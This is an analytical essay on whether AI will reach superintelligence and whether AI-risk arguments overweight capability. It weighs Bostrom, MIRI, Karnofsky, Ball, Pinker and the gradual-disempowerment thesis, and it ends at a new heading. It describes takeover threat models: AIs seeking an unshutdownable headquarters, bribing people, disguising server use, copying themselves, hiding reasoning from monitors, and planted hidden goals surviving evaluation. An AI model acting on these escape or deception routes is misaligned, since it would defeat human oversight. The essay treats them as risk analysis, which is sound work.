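# Will AI become as intelligent as commonly assumed, and does the focus on superintelligence put too much weight on capability?

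## What intelligence, capability and superintelligence mean in this debate

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive domain. Nobody has built it, but much of the writing on AI risk assumes that somebody will, and that its margin over human minds would make it dangerous. Some critics point out that many problems have a best possible result that extra intelligence cannot improve on. Others hold that knowledge, experiments, resources and permission limit progress more than intelligence does. Those who worry about capability answer that an AI could be dangerous without knowing everything, as long as it was better than the people who might stop it.

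### The terms

Part of this debate is about definitions. Intelligence is the ability to find patterns, solve problems and choose effective actions from given information. Capability is what an AI system can do on a task, as shown by its performance. Power is the ability to change the world, and it depends on resources, tools, access and allies as well as intelligence. Access means the actions, systems, data and equipment that an AI can use, whether someone granted them or the AI took them.

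In a hospital, a person can have intelligence, capability or power without having the other two. A first-year medical student may reason faster than anyone on the ward and still be unable to remove an appendix, while a surgeon of ordinary intelligence who has done the operation two thousand times can. If that surgeon moves to a country that does not recognise her licence, she keeps her capability but loses most of her power, because she has no operating theatre, no anaesthetist and no right to operate. The finance director can close the ward, despite being unable to pass the student's exams or do the surgeon's job.

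Researchers do not all draw the lines in these places. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both now at Google DeepMind, defined intelligence in 2007 as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned the phrase into a number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, and each environment μ is a small world with its own rules and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest computer program that describes μ. The score is therefore a weighted total of the agent's performance over every computable environment, in which simple environments count for more. Every agent has the same available moves in a given environment, so the score measures how well an agent uses its access and leaves out how much access it has to begin with. This is easy to miss because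 the definition is based on success, so "more intelligent" can be misread as "gets its way more often".

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the link between intelligence and good decisions but reject giving simpler environments more weight, because they know of no serious reason to think that simpler environments are more likely to be the real one. Other writers prefer not to argue over the word "intelligence". *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page on the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that an AI doing world-class science thousands of times faster than people would have enormous effects whatever we called it. That is a fair point about the label, but it assumes that such fast science would have those effects, which is one of the things in dispute.

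"Superintelligence" also covers a wide range of abilities. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because he did not count them as intellects. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets a much higher standard. It uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" for one that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, does not qualify because it is superhuman in only one domain. There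 are many levels of ability between the median person and that group of experts, so two people who disagree about whether "superintelligence" is coming may have different levels in mind.

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* summarises three kinds of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes in his later work: a mind that thinks faster than people, a large collective of lesser minds, and a mind that is better in quality. The distinction matters because speed may not substitute for quality, just as a dog's mind running a thousand times faster would still be a dog's mind.

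### Problems with a ceiling and problems without a visible one

Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, defines a superintelligence in *Superintelligent* as something that is strongly superhuman or "at least 'optimal'" in every cognitive domain. The definition includes "optimal" because of games like noughts and crosses, which people can already play perfectly.

A problem is bounded if it has a ceiling, a best result that no system could improve on with the available information and resources. Once a system reaches the ceiling, more intelligence cannot improve the outcome. Noughts and crosses is a bounded problem. Martin Gardner, in *The Enduring Appeal of Tic-Tac-Toe*, adapted from a 1957 magazine column, counts 15,120 different sequences for the first five moves alone, but they reduce to a few basic patterns, and a bright child can become unbeatable in about an hour. The only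 way to win is to set a trap, a position with two threats of which the opponent can block just one. If the first player opens in a corner, seven of the eight possible replies allow such a trap, and only the centre square prevents it. A child who knows this reply and a handful of others can avoid every trap.

If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the child's method guarantees at least 0 whatever moves the opponent makes. No opponent can therefore score more than 0 against it, whether that opponent is another child, a grandmaster or any machine that anyone will ever build.

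Gardner notes, however, that against a beginner, a machine that always plays safe will draw many games it could have won. A machine that predicts the beginner's mistakes can do better, sometimes with a reckless move that an expert would punish. So the ceiling depends on the opponent, and extra skill improves results as long as the opponent makes mistakes.

The proof also applies only if the players follow the rules. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a game as pure mathematics, where the board is the whole universe, from the same game between players in a room, where one can bribe, drug or shoot the other. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives a deliberately silly example in which a noughts-and-crosses program gets onto the internet and pays a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its human opponent. Whether the ceiling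 holds in such a case depends on the program's access to the world as well as its intelligence.

Inventing a technology is a different kind of problem. The Arbital entry *Rich domain* calls a domain rich when people cannot search through all the best strategies and cannot prove that some outcome is out of reach. Arbital's example is an eleventh-century household that wants to cool its rooms. Its members could follow a plan to bring in cold water from the river, but they would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they lack the physics that explains why it works. Nobody in that century could have listed all the options and picked the best.

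The air conditioner example shows that people cannot see the upper limit on how well some problems can be solved. It is weaker evidence that a lack of intelligence held the eleventh century back. A genius of the time who understood the sketch would still have had no compressor, refrigerant or electricity, which people needed centuries of experiment and manufacture to develop. A bottleneck is an input whose shortage limits progress in this way, so that more of everything else helps little.

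Other limits come from missing information. Dominitz and Manski use the example of US election polls, which now commonly get answers from fewer than 2 percent of the people approached. Approaching ten times as many people at the same response rate reduces random error, but the main difficulty remains that nobody knows how the people who did not answer will vote. A forecaster can look for a different kind of data or make an assumption about those people, but the stronger the assumption, the less reason there is to believe it. The problem is harder in medicine, because a patient who took treatment B cannot also show what treatment A would have done. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that the dominant type of machine learning will outperform people on such problems.

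Their doubt is about current methods, and a future system might choose its assumptions better. But reasoning alone would still not supply the missing answers. Where the information does not exist or cannot be measured, the uncertainty cannot be reduced. Where the information is in someone's files, an AI with access to them could perform better than one without.

None of this shows that ceilings are low. Yudkowsky remarks that a supernova is not infinitely hot, but a flame-retardant suit is still no help against it. Sotala similarly argues that real limits on how far anyone can foresee events do not imply that humans are already close to those limits. A critic who argues from ceilings therefore has to show both that a ceiling exists and that people are near it. Both are easy to show for noughts and crosses. For most problems that matter, it is hard to measure how close people are to the ceiling,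 and returns usually diminish below it, with each further unit of intelligence or effort adding less than the one before.

### How the assumption took shape

The idea that machine intelligence would far exceed the human level is about sixty years old. The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The paper became famous for its argument that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a process in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. Good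 wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century, and expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. The first prediction was wrong, but the second has held up well.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge treated Good's condition as the main difficulty. He argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought locking it up would also fail, and asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. With years of subjective time to think, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" to give the masters that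 would also lead to escape. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote that the prediction could fail if engineers were unable to automate the design of increasingly complex hardware, because progress in computing would then level off and the runaway growth in intelligence would never begin.

Bostrom gave the assumption its most influential form. Bostrom (2009) stated its premise most plainly in a short essay, *Superintelligence*, writing that human brain power is "arguably" the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilization. In a book of the same name, Bostrom (2014) used a comparison with other animals to connect intelligence to power. Humans dominate other animals because of their brains, not their muscles, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas.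 If machines surpassed people in general intelligence, the fate of humanity might depend on the machines in the same way.

The gorilla comparison rests on a single case, and it compares species rather than individual minds. One unarmed person in a forest has little power over gorillas. The threat to them comes from a civilization with roads, rifles and several billion people. Bostrom's 2009 essay reasonably credits human brains with producing that civilization, but the comparison does not show how quickly a new, more intelligent mind could build an equivalent or take over the existing one.

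### Four questions that often pass for one

By 2014 the argument contained answers to four separate questions: how intelligent AI will become, how much extra intelligence helps with a given problem, whether intelligence leads to power, and where safety effort should go. Writers on both sides often answer all four at once, and so treat evidence about one as evidence about the others.

Someone can expect AI to far surpass human intelligence and still reject all the conclusions usually drawn from that. Imagine an AI that reasons better than any biologist and works on a cancer drug. Much of what determines whether a molecule helps patients is not in any dataset, so the AI's shortlist of candidates may be only somewhat better than the best human team's. The AI also has no laboratory and cannot enrol patients, and a regulator decides which drugs reach the market. The company's safety officer might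 then reasonably spend the budget on controlling who can order chemicals through the system, and worry less about how intelligent the next version will be. All of this is compatible with the AI being a superintelligence, though each step rests on a factual assumption that could be wrong.

The bets are connected. Greater intelligence may help an AI break into a laboratory's computers or talk a technician into running an unapproved experiment. If it helps a lot with such tasks, an AI that starts without access may gain it, and the doubt about power weakens.

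The parties do not always take the positions one would expect. Genewein and colleagues, who think it unlikely that AI will plateau near the human level, also write that superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". They add that its interfaces with the world, along with law and regulation, will matter greatly, but they leave these out of their forecasts. Yudkowsky, who is far more alarmed, holds that most problems in making AI safe should appear before AI reaches full superintelligence. If so, safety work on weaker systems is urgent even for someone who answers yes to every other question.

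By December 2026, AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checkable proofs, and had translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They had also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the widely used Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them. Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. Their abilities are uneven, and the same system can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

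## The view that growing capability drives the main risks

Today's AI is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, but this does not reassure people who fear rising capability. *The Problem*, published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, predicts that weak AIs will show this mix and that strong ones will fall well outside the human range.

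People who hold this view agree that danger grows with ability, but they disagree about how capable an AI would have to be to pose the main risks. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares have written mostly about AI far above the human level, which would find strategies that people could neither foresee nor stop. Others think an AI somewhat better than people would be enough, or even one no better than people if it ran fast and in very large numbers.

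### From human limits to human defeat

The strong version of this view starts from the claim that human intelligence is not a natural maximum. MIRI argues that accidents of biology constrained it. A wider birth canal would have made it harder to walk upright, so evolution had little room to enlarge the brain. By contrast, a company that wants ten times the computing power can sometimes connect ten times as many chips. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. In games, AI has tended to pass the human level quickly. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of Go and no records of human play, and three days later it was better than any person.

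Few people in this debate reject the claim. Even Dean Ball, in *2023*, a 2026 essay that dismisses the usual takeover scenarios, expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within a decade. Unlike a struggle for power, Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited free practice, so the example proves less than it seems to. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) made the strong version famous, accept some of this. On the book's companion page, *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, they grant that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, and deny only that AI will reach a limit close to the human level.

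The next claim is that a more intelligent machine need not have the same goals as people. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. He also proposed the "instrumental convergence" thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. An AI trying to cure malaria and an AI trying to raise a share price would both do better with more money and computers, and both would fail if somebody switched them off. MIRI compares this to Stockfish, a chess program that takes its opponent's pieces because doing so helps it win, not because it hates the opponent. However, the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible and doesn't settle which ones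 companies are likely to build.

MIRI thinks developers are very likely to build AIs with the wrong goals. Developers reward a modern AI for good behaviour during training and accept whatever internal machinery produces it, rather than writing its goals line by line. Many different goals could produce the same behaviour. MIRI's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured those who left the most descendants, yet people ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well until junk food was invented. So even developers who chose the right goal might fail to get it into the system. MIRI adds that tests would not reveal the failure, since an AI that meant to seize power could behave well until it had a real chance of success.

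Some experimental evidence supports the point about tests. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which MIRI cites, Anthropic researchers gave a model secret instructions during training and found that it could keep them secret during evaluation. This is good evidence that tests can miss a hidden goal. But the researchers planted this goal, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces one.

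The last step in the argument is that the more capable side usually wins a conflict. *AI can win a conflict against us*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people would defeat the world's chimpanzees even if the chimpanzees united and matched us in number. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives the example of the British colonisation of Australia, in which a society with better technology and organisation took the land of small, dispersed communities and treated their interests as negligible. The argument doesn't require predicting how the stronger side will win, just as an amateur can be fairly sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without foreseeing the grandmaster's moves.

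These cases differ in what gave the winners their advantage. The settlers were not more intelligent than Aboriginal Australians, but they had guns, ships and an industrial state behind them. The chimpanzee comparison, like Bostrom's with gorillas, depends on human civilization, but people had roughly modern brains for some 290,000 years before they began farming. In a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects more generally that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power. A defender can reply that an AI would not have to repeat those 290,000 years, since it starts with much of what people have written down.

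To estimate the minimum advantage a superintelligence would have over people, MIRI asks readers to picture it as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. In one week they would do 10,000 weeks of thinking, or about 192 years, which MIRI rounds to two hundred years of "scientific progress". MIRI concludes that people facing such a nation would be like an 11th-century army facing a modern one.

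But faster thinking does not speed up progress by the same factor, as MIRI concedes a few lines later. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years to develop, five of them thinking and five testing. At 10,000 times the thinking speed, it would still take about five years. Similarly, a contributor to a discussion in the newsletter Understanding AI says that a million fast AIs could design a rocket much sooner, but somebody would still have to build and test it. MIRI answers that a fast mind would find ways to test less, as designers of space probes do with careful plans and cheap simulations, and would prefer tiny machines or engineered microbes, on which experiments run faster. If that cut the testing to a tenth, the weapon would take six months, but nobody has shown how much testing can be avoided or sped up in these ways.

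Part of the strong version is true by definition. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), another companion page by Yudkowsky and Soares, includes in its definition of a superintelligent AI the assumption that no person or group could compete with it in any practically important domain. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in Reason, accuses them of smuggling their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. This is a little unfair, because the book gives a chapter of reasons for the assumption. But anyone who adopts the definition has already assumed that a superintelligent AI would win, and should then be much less sure that a given AI will meet the definition.

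MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at more than 90 percent if governments do not step in. A chain of four claims reaches 90 percent only if each has a probability of about 97 percent, given the claims before it. The analogies with evolution, chimpanzees and colonial Australia do not justify that much confidence, but the argument is alarming even with less. At 70 percent for each claim, the chance that all four are true is still 24 percent.

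### Better than people, or as good in large numbers

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call superintelligence "plausibly overkill" for human extinction, and the takeover story in their book starts with an AI only slightly smarter than people. Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, based his 2026 reply to Ball on the same idea. Ball had argued that intelligence is neither omniscience nor omnipotence, and that an AI's attempt to take over the world would fail because it involves too many difficult steps. Lermen answered that "better than us is enough". Yudkowsky once suggested that a superintelligence could work out relativity from a few frames of a falling apple. Lermen is willing to give up that claim, since engineering a bioweapon doesn't require such an ability.

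Lermen asks readers to imagine being given a tiger cub and to think about what it will be in a year. The grown tiger stands for a world with a billion robots, in which AI does nearly all jobs and runs the armed forces, media and biological laboratories. To take over, an AI would need to secure its electricity supply, act in the physical world and push people aside, and in such a world it would already have the means to do much of this.

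The tiger cub analogy is weakest on its most important point, how an AI would gain power. A cub grows up as long as somebody feeds it, but an AI comes to run an army only if the army installs it or it breaks in. Lermen expects armies to install AI because it will be so useful, and does not trust other AIs to monitor it afterwards, since they might cooperate with it or it might hide its reasoning from them.

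A commenter on Ball's essay gives the weaker version a clearer threshold, which is that AI must be able to do every job in the economy, including building the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. The commenter argues that a takeover requires only this, which is easier than Ball's main example of a limit on intelligence, forecasting exactly where every river and lake will lie on a newly wet planet. People already do these jobs, so no law of nature forbids it. The commenter agrees with Ball that a takeover is unlikely if AI cannot do them all, because the AIs could not keep themselves running afterwards.

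The commenter asks Ball to name the economic tasks that AI will never manage, and to change his mind if AI manages them. This test is useful because it could show either side to be wrong. But some tasks, such as building a chip-printing machine, are beyond any single person too. Many companies build these machines together, using factories, suppliers and skills that nobody has fully written down, so an AI that matched each of their engineers would still need the factories.

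Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs could defeat humanity even if none of them was more capable than a skilled person. He set aside the question of why they would want to, and asked what would happen if they tried. His argument depends on the fact that an AI costs far more computing to train than to run. Using a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposed that the first AI able to do any remote worker's job would arrive around 2036, take 10^30 arithmetic operations to train and need 10^14 operations per second to run. Whoever trained it could spend the same amount of computing on copies:

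10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds

10^16 seconds ÷ (3.15 × 10^7 seconds per year) ≈ 317 million years

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky compares this with a world working-age population of about 5 billion, of which 300 million is about 6 percent, and notes that the copies would outnumber the American armed forces by more than a hundred to one. Because copies do not sleep, each could work all 8,760 hours in a year, while a full-time employee works perhaps 2,000. At human speed, 300 million copies would therefore do the work of well over a billion people.

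The result is a ratio, so any error in the inputs changes it proportionally. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes about a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate. Using her central figure, with the same amount of training computation, reduces the number of copies to about 30 million. Karnofsky says that using Cotra's central estimates throughout would give a larger population, though at a later date. A reader objected that a company that had spent its whole budget renting computers for training would have no money left to run anything. Karnofsky replied that investors who had funded a speculative project would probably pay as much again once it had worked, and that computing would soon get cheaper.

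People could still stop several hundred million AI workers by switching off the rented servers they run on. Karnofsky therefore expects the AIs to look for a "headquarters", a place with computers that people cannot shut down. They might bribe, threaten or honestly persuade human allies to rent property for them, or disguise their use of a company's servers as ordinary work. From a headquarters, they could earn money, buy more computers and develop weapons. He thinks keeping the number of AIs low would not remove the danger, because a single escaped AI could break into enough servers to copy itself and then pay for more.

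This plan works only if the copies cooperate. Another reader asked why AIs that emerged in different places for different purposes should share goals any more than people do. Karnofsky thought it reasonably likely that they would, since similar training should make them more like one another than like people, but he did not claim to know. This is a serious gap, because if the copies are divided among rival goals, no side has all 300 million of them.

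### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of their civilization without any sudden jump in AI ability or any AI that plots against them. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without people. A state that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and give them a say. If it could fund itself by taxing AI companies' profits, it would have much less reason to do so.

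In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Both figures depend on people having paid work. If AI does the work, most income no longer goes to workers, and fewer companies have a reason to make what people want.

This can happen without anyone intending it. A firm that insists on a human decision for every investment will lose business to a firm that lets an AI decide faster. Students will avoid professions that they expect AI to take over, so the supply of trained people will shrink before the AI is ready. Companies that profit from the change will spend some of the profits on influencing voters and governments, making the change harder for either to reverse.

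Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. Under absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Under relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose their influence. If the economy grew by 10 percent a year and people's incomes by 3 percent, people would earn 2.4 times as much after thirty years. Most of them might not notice anything wrong, even though their share of the economy would have fallen to a seventh of what it was.

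*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, lists the AI's competence in gradual loss of control as "variable". The harm comes from many AIs being deeply embedded in society, and none of them has to be exceptionally capable. But they must be good enough to replace people in most roles, which is still demanding.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, such as job losses that weaken workers and so lead to more job losses. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that people also interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and that it would be historically unusual for a society to slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He adds that the mere expectation of powerful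 AI could cause major social conflict before the AI arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance. They argue that economic pressure would corrupt the political and cultural means of resisting, and that those who refuse to hand over work to AI will lose out to those who do. Resistance could plausibly fail for these reasons, but they do not measure how strong the pressure would be, nor does Jedlička measure the resistance. Kulveit and colleagues argue more convincingly that humans could gradually lose influence than that the loss would be permanent.

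### What needs superintelligence and what needs wide deployment

The arguments make different demands on the AI and on the people around it.

| What has to be true | AI far above people | Many human-level copies | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI goes far beyond the human level | Yes | No | No |
| AI has goals that conflict with people's | Yes | Yes, and the copies must cooperate | No |
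| People deploy AI widely | No, if it can gain access by itself | It helps; otherwise AIs must steal or rent computers | Yes |
| People fail to stop it in time | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some routes to disaster do not fit in any of the three columns. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that AI might destroy humanity quickly because minds only slightly beyond our own could find highly destructive ideas. In that case, the risk would depend mainly on how hard the ideas are to find, and a small advantage in intelligence could be enough. Michael Nielsen (2025), a scientist at the Astera Institute, thinks the basic danger is the raw power that superintelligence would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not any AI goes rogue. A perfectly obedient AI would still be dangerous if its owner wanted to create a plague. Forethought's *Preparing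 for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls a superintelligence as a separate danger.

Bostrom's own work suggests that very high intelligence is useful for overcoming opposition. He asks how capable an agent would have to be to eventually settle much of the reachable universe if it were patient, careful about catastrophic risks and unopposed. According to the notes in *Superintelligence 8*, this threshold appears to be low, and human intelligence already passes it. In practice somebody will try to stop the agent, so it needs superhuman ability, strength of numbers or other people's consent.

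The risk also depends on how long developers can work with near-human AI before anything obviously superintelligent exists. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* judged a takeover about three times less likely if developers have three years. This is a personal estimate, but the reasoning is sound, because three years with AIs that are dangerous but still beatable would give people a chance to learn from failures. MIRI doubts that those lessons would carry over to an AI that could actually seize control.

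In *The Three AI Pills*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, holds that it matters how capable AI eventually becomes, even if the weaker arguments succeed. He claims that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about future capabilities, and sorts people by how many of three "pills" they have taken. Someone who has taken the AI pill takes seriously what AI can already do. The AGI pill adds the belief that AI will do a great deal more, including most digital work. The ASI pill adds the belief that, within our natural lifetimes, AI will do approximately everything better than people. Mowshowitz has taken all three. He considers it unreasonable to stop before the AGI pill, and coherent but mistaken to take the AGI pill without the ASI pill.

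He blames the mistake mostly on what he calls "intelligence denialism", the idea that minds cannot get much more intelligent than a smart human or that being smarter does not achieve much. A reader of Mowshowitz's essay offered a more careful version, comparing intelligence to the roundness of a wheel, which can always be increased but with less and less effect on the ride. The reader did not claim to know whether this was true or what evidence would support it. Mowshowitz says that a sustained period of clearly diminishing returns would move him towards the AGI-only position.

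Mowshowitz nevertheless argues in public mostly from the modest claims. He thinks superintelligence may well produce exotic technologies such as self-replicating nanomachines, but he has mostly stopped mentioning them because opponents attack the exotic claim and then dismiss everything else. His analogy is James Bond, who may or may not have a marvellous gadget but certainly has a gun, which is all he needs. Mowshowitz holds that the AGI pill is enough to justify most of the policies under serious discussion in August 2026, such as safety testing, audits and export controls, but he links the case for a full international pause to the ASI pill.

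Mowshowitz's claim about disagreements is only partly right. Like Lermen, Ball expects machines more intelligent than people. The two disagree more about what a future AI could achieve against opponents, or without enough knowledge or money, than about how intelligent it will become. Mowshowitz can call all of this "capability" only if he uses the word to mean power as well as intelligence. Jedlička could accept every forecast that Kulveit and colleagues make about AI and still reject their conclusion, because they disagree about how people will react.

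A critic can go further and argue that the weaker version is no longer about intelligence. A hostile army of 300 million ordinary people would be terrifying because of its size, not its intelligence. Karnofsky's AIs are dangerous because of their numbers, and Lermen's because they already control the robots and the weapons. If so, the main things to monitor are how many AIs people run and what they connect them to.

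Supporters of the view reply that AIs are run in large numbers and given access because they are capable. Nobody would pay to run 300 million copies of a useless AI. MIRI says that an AI buried deep underground without a network connection would be harmless but also pointless, and that developers give AI access because they want it to change the world. A capable AI may also gain access that nobody gave it. Karnofsky expected AIs to find security holes in their owners' servers, and AI agents have since broken out of test environments and into outside systems. Mowshowitz says that an AI with every human mental skill, running fast and at scale, would find physical access "trivial to get".

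The reply is convincing for computers, where a stolen password can be enough, but less so for laboratories, factories and armies, where somebody has to build the equipment and agree to hand over control. Capability makes people want to do that, but they can still refuse. Kulveit and colleagues would say that those who refuse will lose out to competitors. That is probably true of a firm deciding whether to let AI handle its purchasing, but less obviously true of a government deciding whether to let AI control its nuclear arsenal, because a government has no customers to lose by refusing.

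## The view that intelligence is not what holds progress or power back

Ball has said he would support a ban on AI development if an AI could turn molecular engineering into a mature technology overnight merely by being intelligent enough. He doesn't think any amount of intelligence can do that. He expects machines to overtake people in intelligence, so further progress in AI would not in itself refute him, as it would refute a critic who thought AI was about to stall.

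Ball complains that the people he calls "doomers" treat intelligence as the only bottleneck. He reads them as assuming that a machine with enough of it could overcome every other shortage. He counts knowledge, experiments, money and human oversight as bottlenecks too.

### What thinking alone can't supply

Ball defines intelligence as the ability to extract patterns from data. A more intelligent person usually finds a better-fitting pattern, or finds the same pattern sooner. People still learn from far fewer examples than language models, which train on trillions of lines of code before they can program well. Ball gives this gap little weight, although many critics base their argument on it.

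Ball puts more weight on the fact that a pattern-finder needs something to observe. He writes that Aristotle was surely more intelligent than him, but that he himself would get the better mark in a biology exam. He then imagines Aristotle raising a baby who will grow up to have an IQ of 1,000. He strongly doubts that the child would invent all of modern science within a few decades, because "first principles do not have unbounded explanatory power". To learn about bacteria, for instance, the child would need a microscope, and before that somebody who could make good lenses.

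Unlike that child, an AI learns from much of what people have written since Aristotle, so the example doesn't show how much a better mind could get out of existing knowledge. The example also tests whether the child could develop all of modern science, but a child who got only as far as gunpowder could still have changed warfare across the ancient Mediterranean.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, makes a similar case in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had challenged him to a public debate on AI, and Pinker chose to reply in writing. In a passage that Alexander quotes in his reply, Pinker accuses those who fear superintelligence of treating intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals, through dull and clever people, to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems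 well and others badly, and that it depends on knowledge of the world it can get only by observation and experiment.

Pinker has been wrong about language models before. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that in a 2022 exchange Pinker and several others were more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, than by its abilities. Models of that period could fail to count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and they did. By October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the open letter, Pinker concedes that he underestimated how capable language models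 would become and that he did not expect AI companies to release products so recklessly.

This record is a good reason to discount Pinker's forecasts of what AI will be unable to do, but it matters less for his claim about observation. Mathematicians can check a proof without looking beyond the page, so a machine that solves Navier-Stokes has shown great skill at a task that needs no new facts about the world. Alexander says his argument requires only that AI keeps improving until it passes human intelligence. Ball grants this but disagrees about what the AI could then do.

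Ball's main example of a limit is a dry, mountainous planet that is about to gain an atmosphere, rain and seasons. He imagines giving a superintelligence a map of the planet and asking exactly where every river, lake and ocean will be in fifty years. Ball holds that no calculation could produce the answer before the events themselves had played out, an idea he takes from the scientist Stephen Wolfram, who calls it computational irreducibility. He argues that cells, animals, ecosystems and economies can present the same difficulty, so people learn about them mostly by trying things out. Scientists run experiments and entrepreneurs start companies, which takes time and often money. Ball has long promoted automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments in parallel, because he thinks an AI's predictions are of little use until somebody can test them.

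Suppose he is right about the planet. In a struggle between its people and an AI, neither side could predict where the rivers would run. A poker player who plays better than her opponents still takes their money over a long evening, even though she cannot see their cards. Getting a result also doesn't always require a forecast. An engineer who wants a lake in a particular valley builds a dam rather than working out fifty years of rainfall to see whether a lake will form there.

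But uncertainty would hurt an AI that wanted to replace people more than it would hurt people. People already own the power stations and run the armies, so the AI would need a long plan to go right, and surprises could derail it, while people would need only to notice the plan and stop it. Uncertainty helps people for as long as they hold the stronger position, and if an AI ever held it, uncertainty would help the AI in the same way.

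### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Some of what an AI would need to know is in people's heads or in locked files. Ball gives the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced computer chips. Taiwanese law forbids publishing some of its knowledge. Other parts cannot be written down, and no single employee has them, because they exist only in how thousands of people work together. Ball presents this as a case of the knowledge problem, which Friedrich Hayek used to argue against central planning. Hayek held that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among so many people that no planner could collect it, and Ball thinks a superintelligence would be in the planner's position.

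Hayek also explained how prices let people use scattered knowledge without collecting it. A phone company doesn't know how to etch a chip, so it orders chips from TSMC. An AI with money and a plausible company name might be able to place the same order, so scattered knowledge would not keep it from getting chips, though it would keep it from making them without TSMC's staff. This is a real obstacle to any AI that wanted to do away with people, or that people refused to serve.

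TSMC partly controls how long the obstacle would last. New engineers pick up unwritten skills by working beside people who have them. If the company used AI systems at every stage of production to watch the machines and advise the engineers, the systems might learn a good deal in the same way. An AI that TSMC kept out would have to steal what it could, which would not include the engineers' habit of working together.

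### Los Alamos and the Wright brothers

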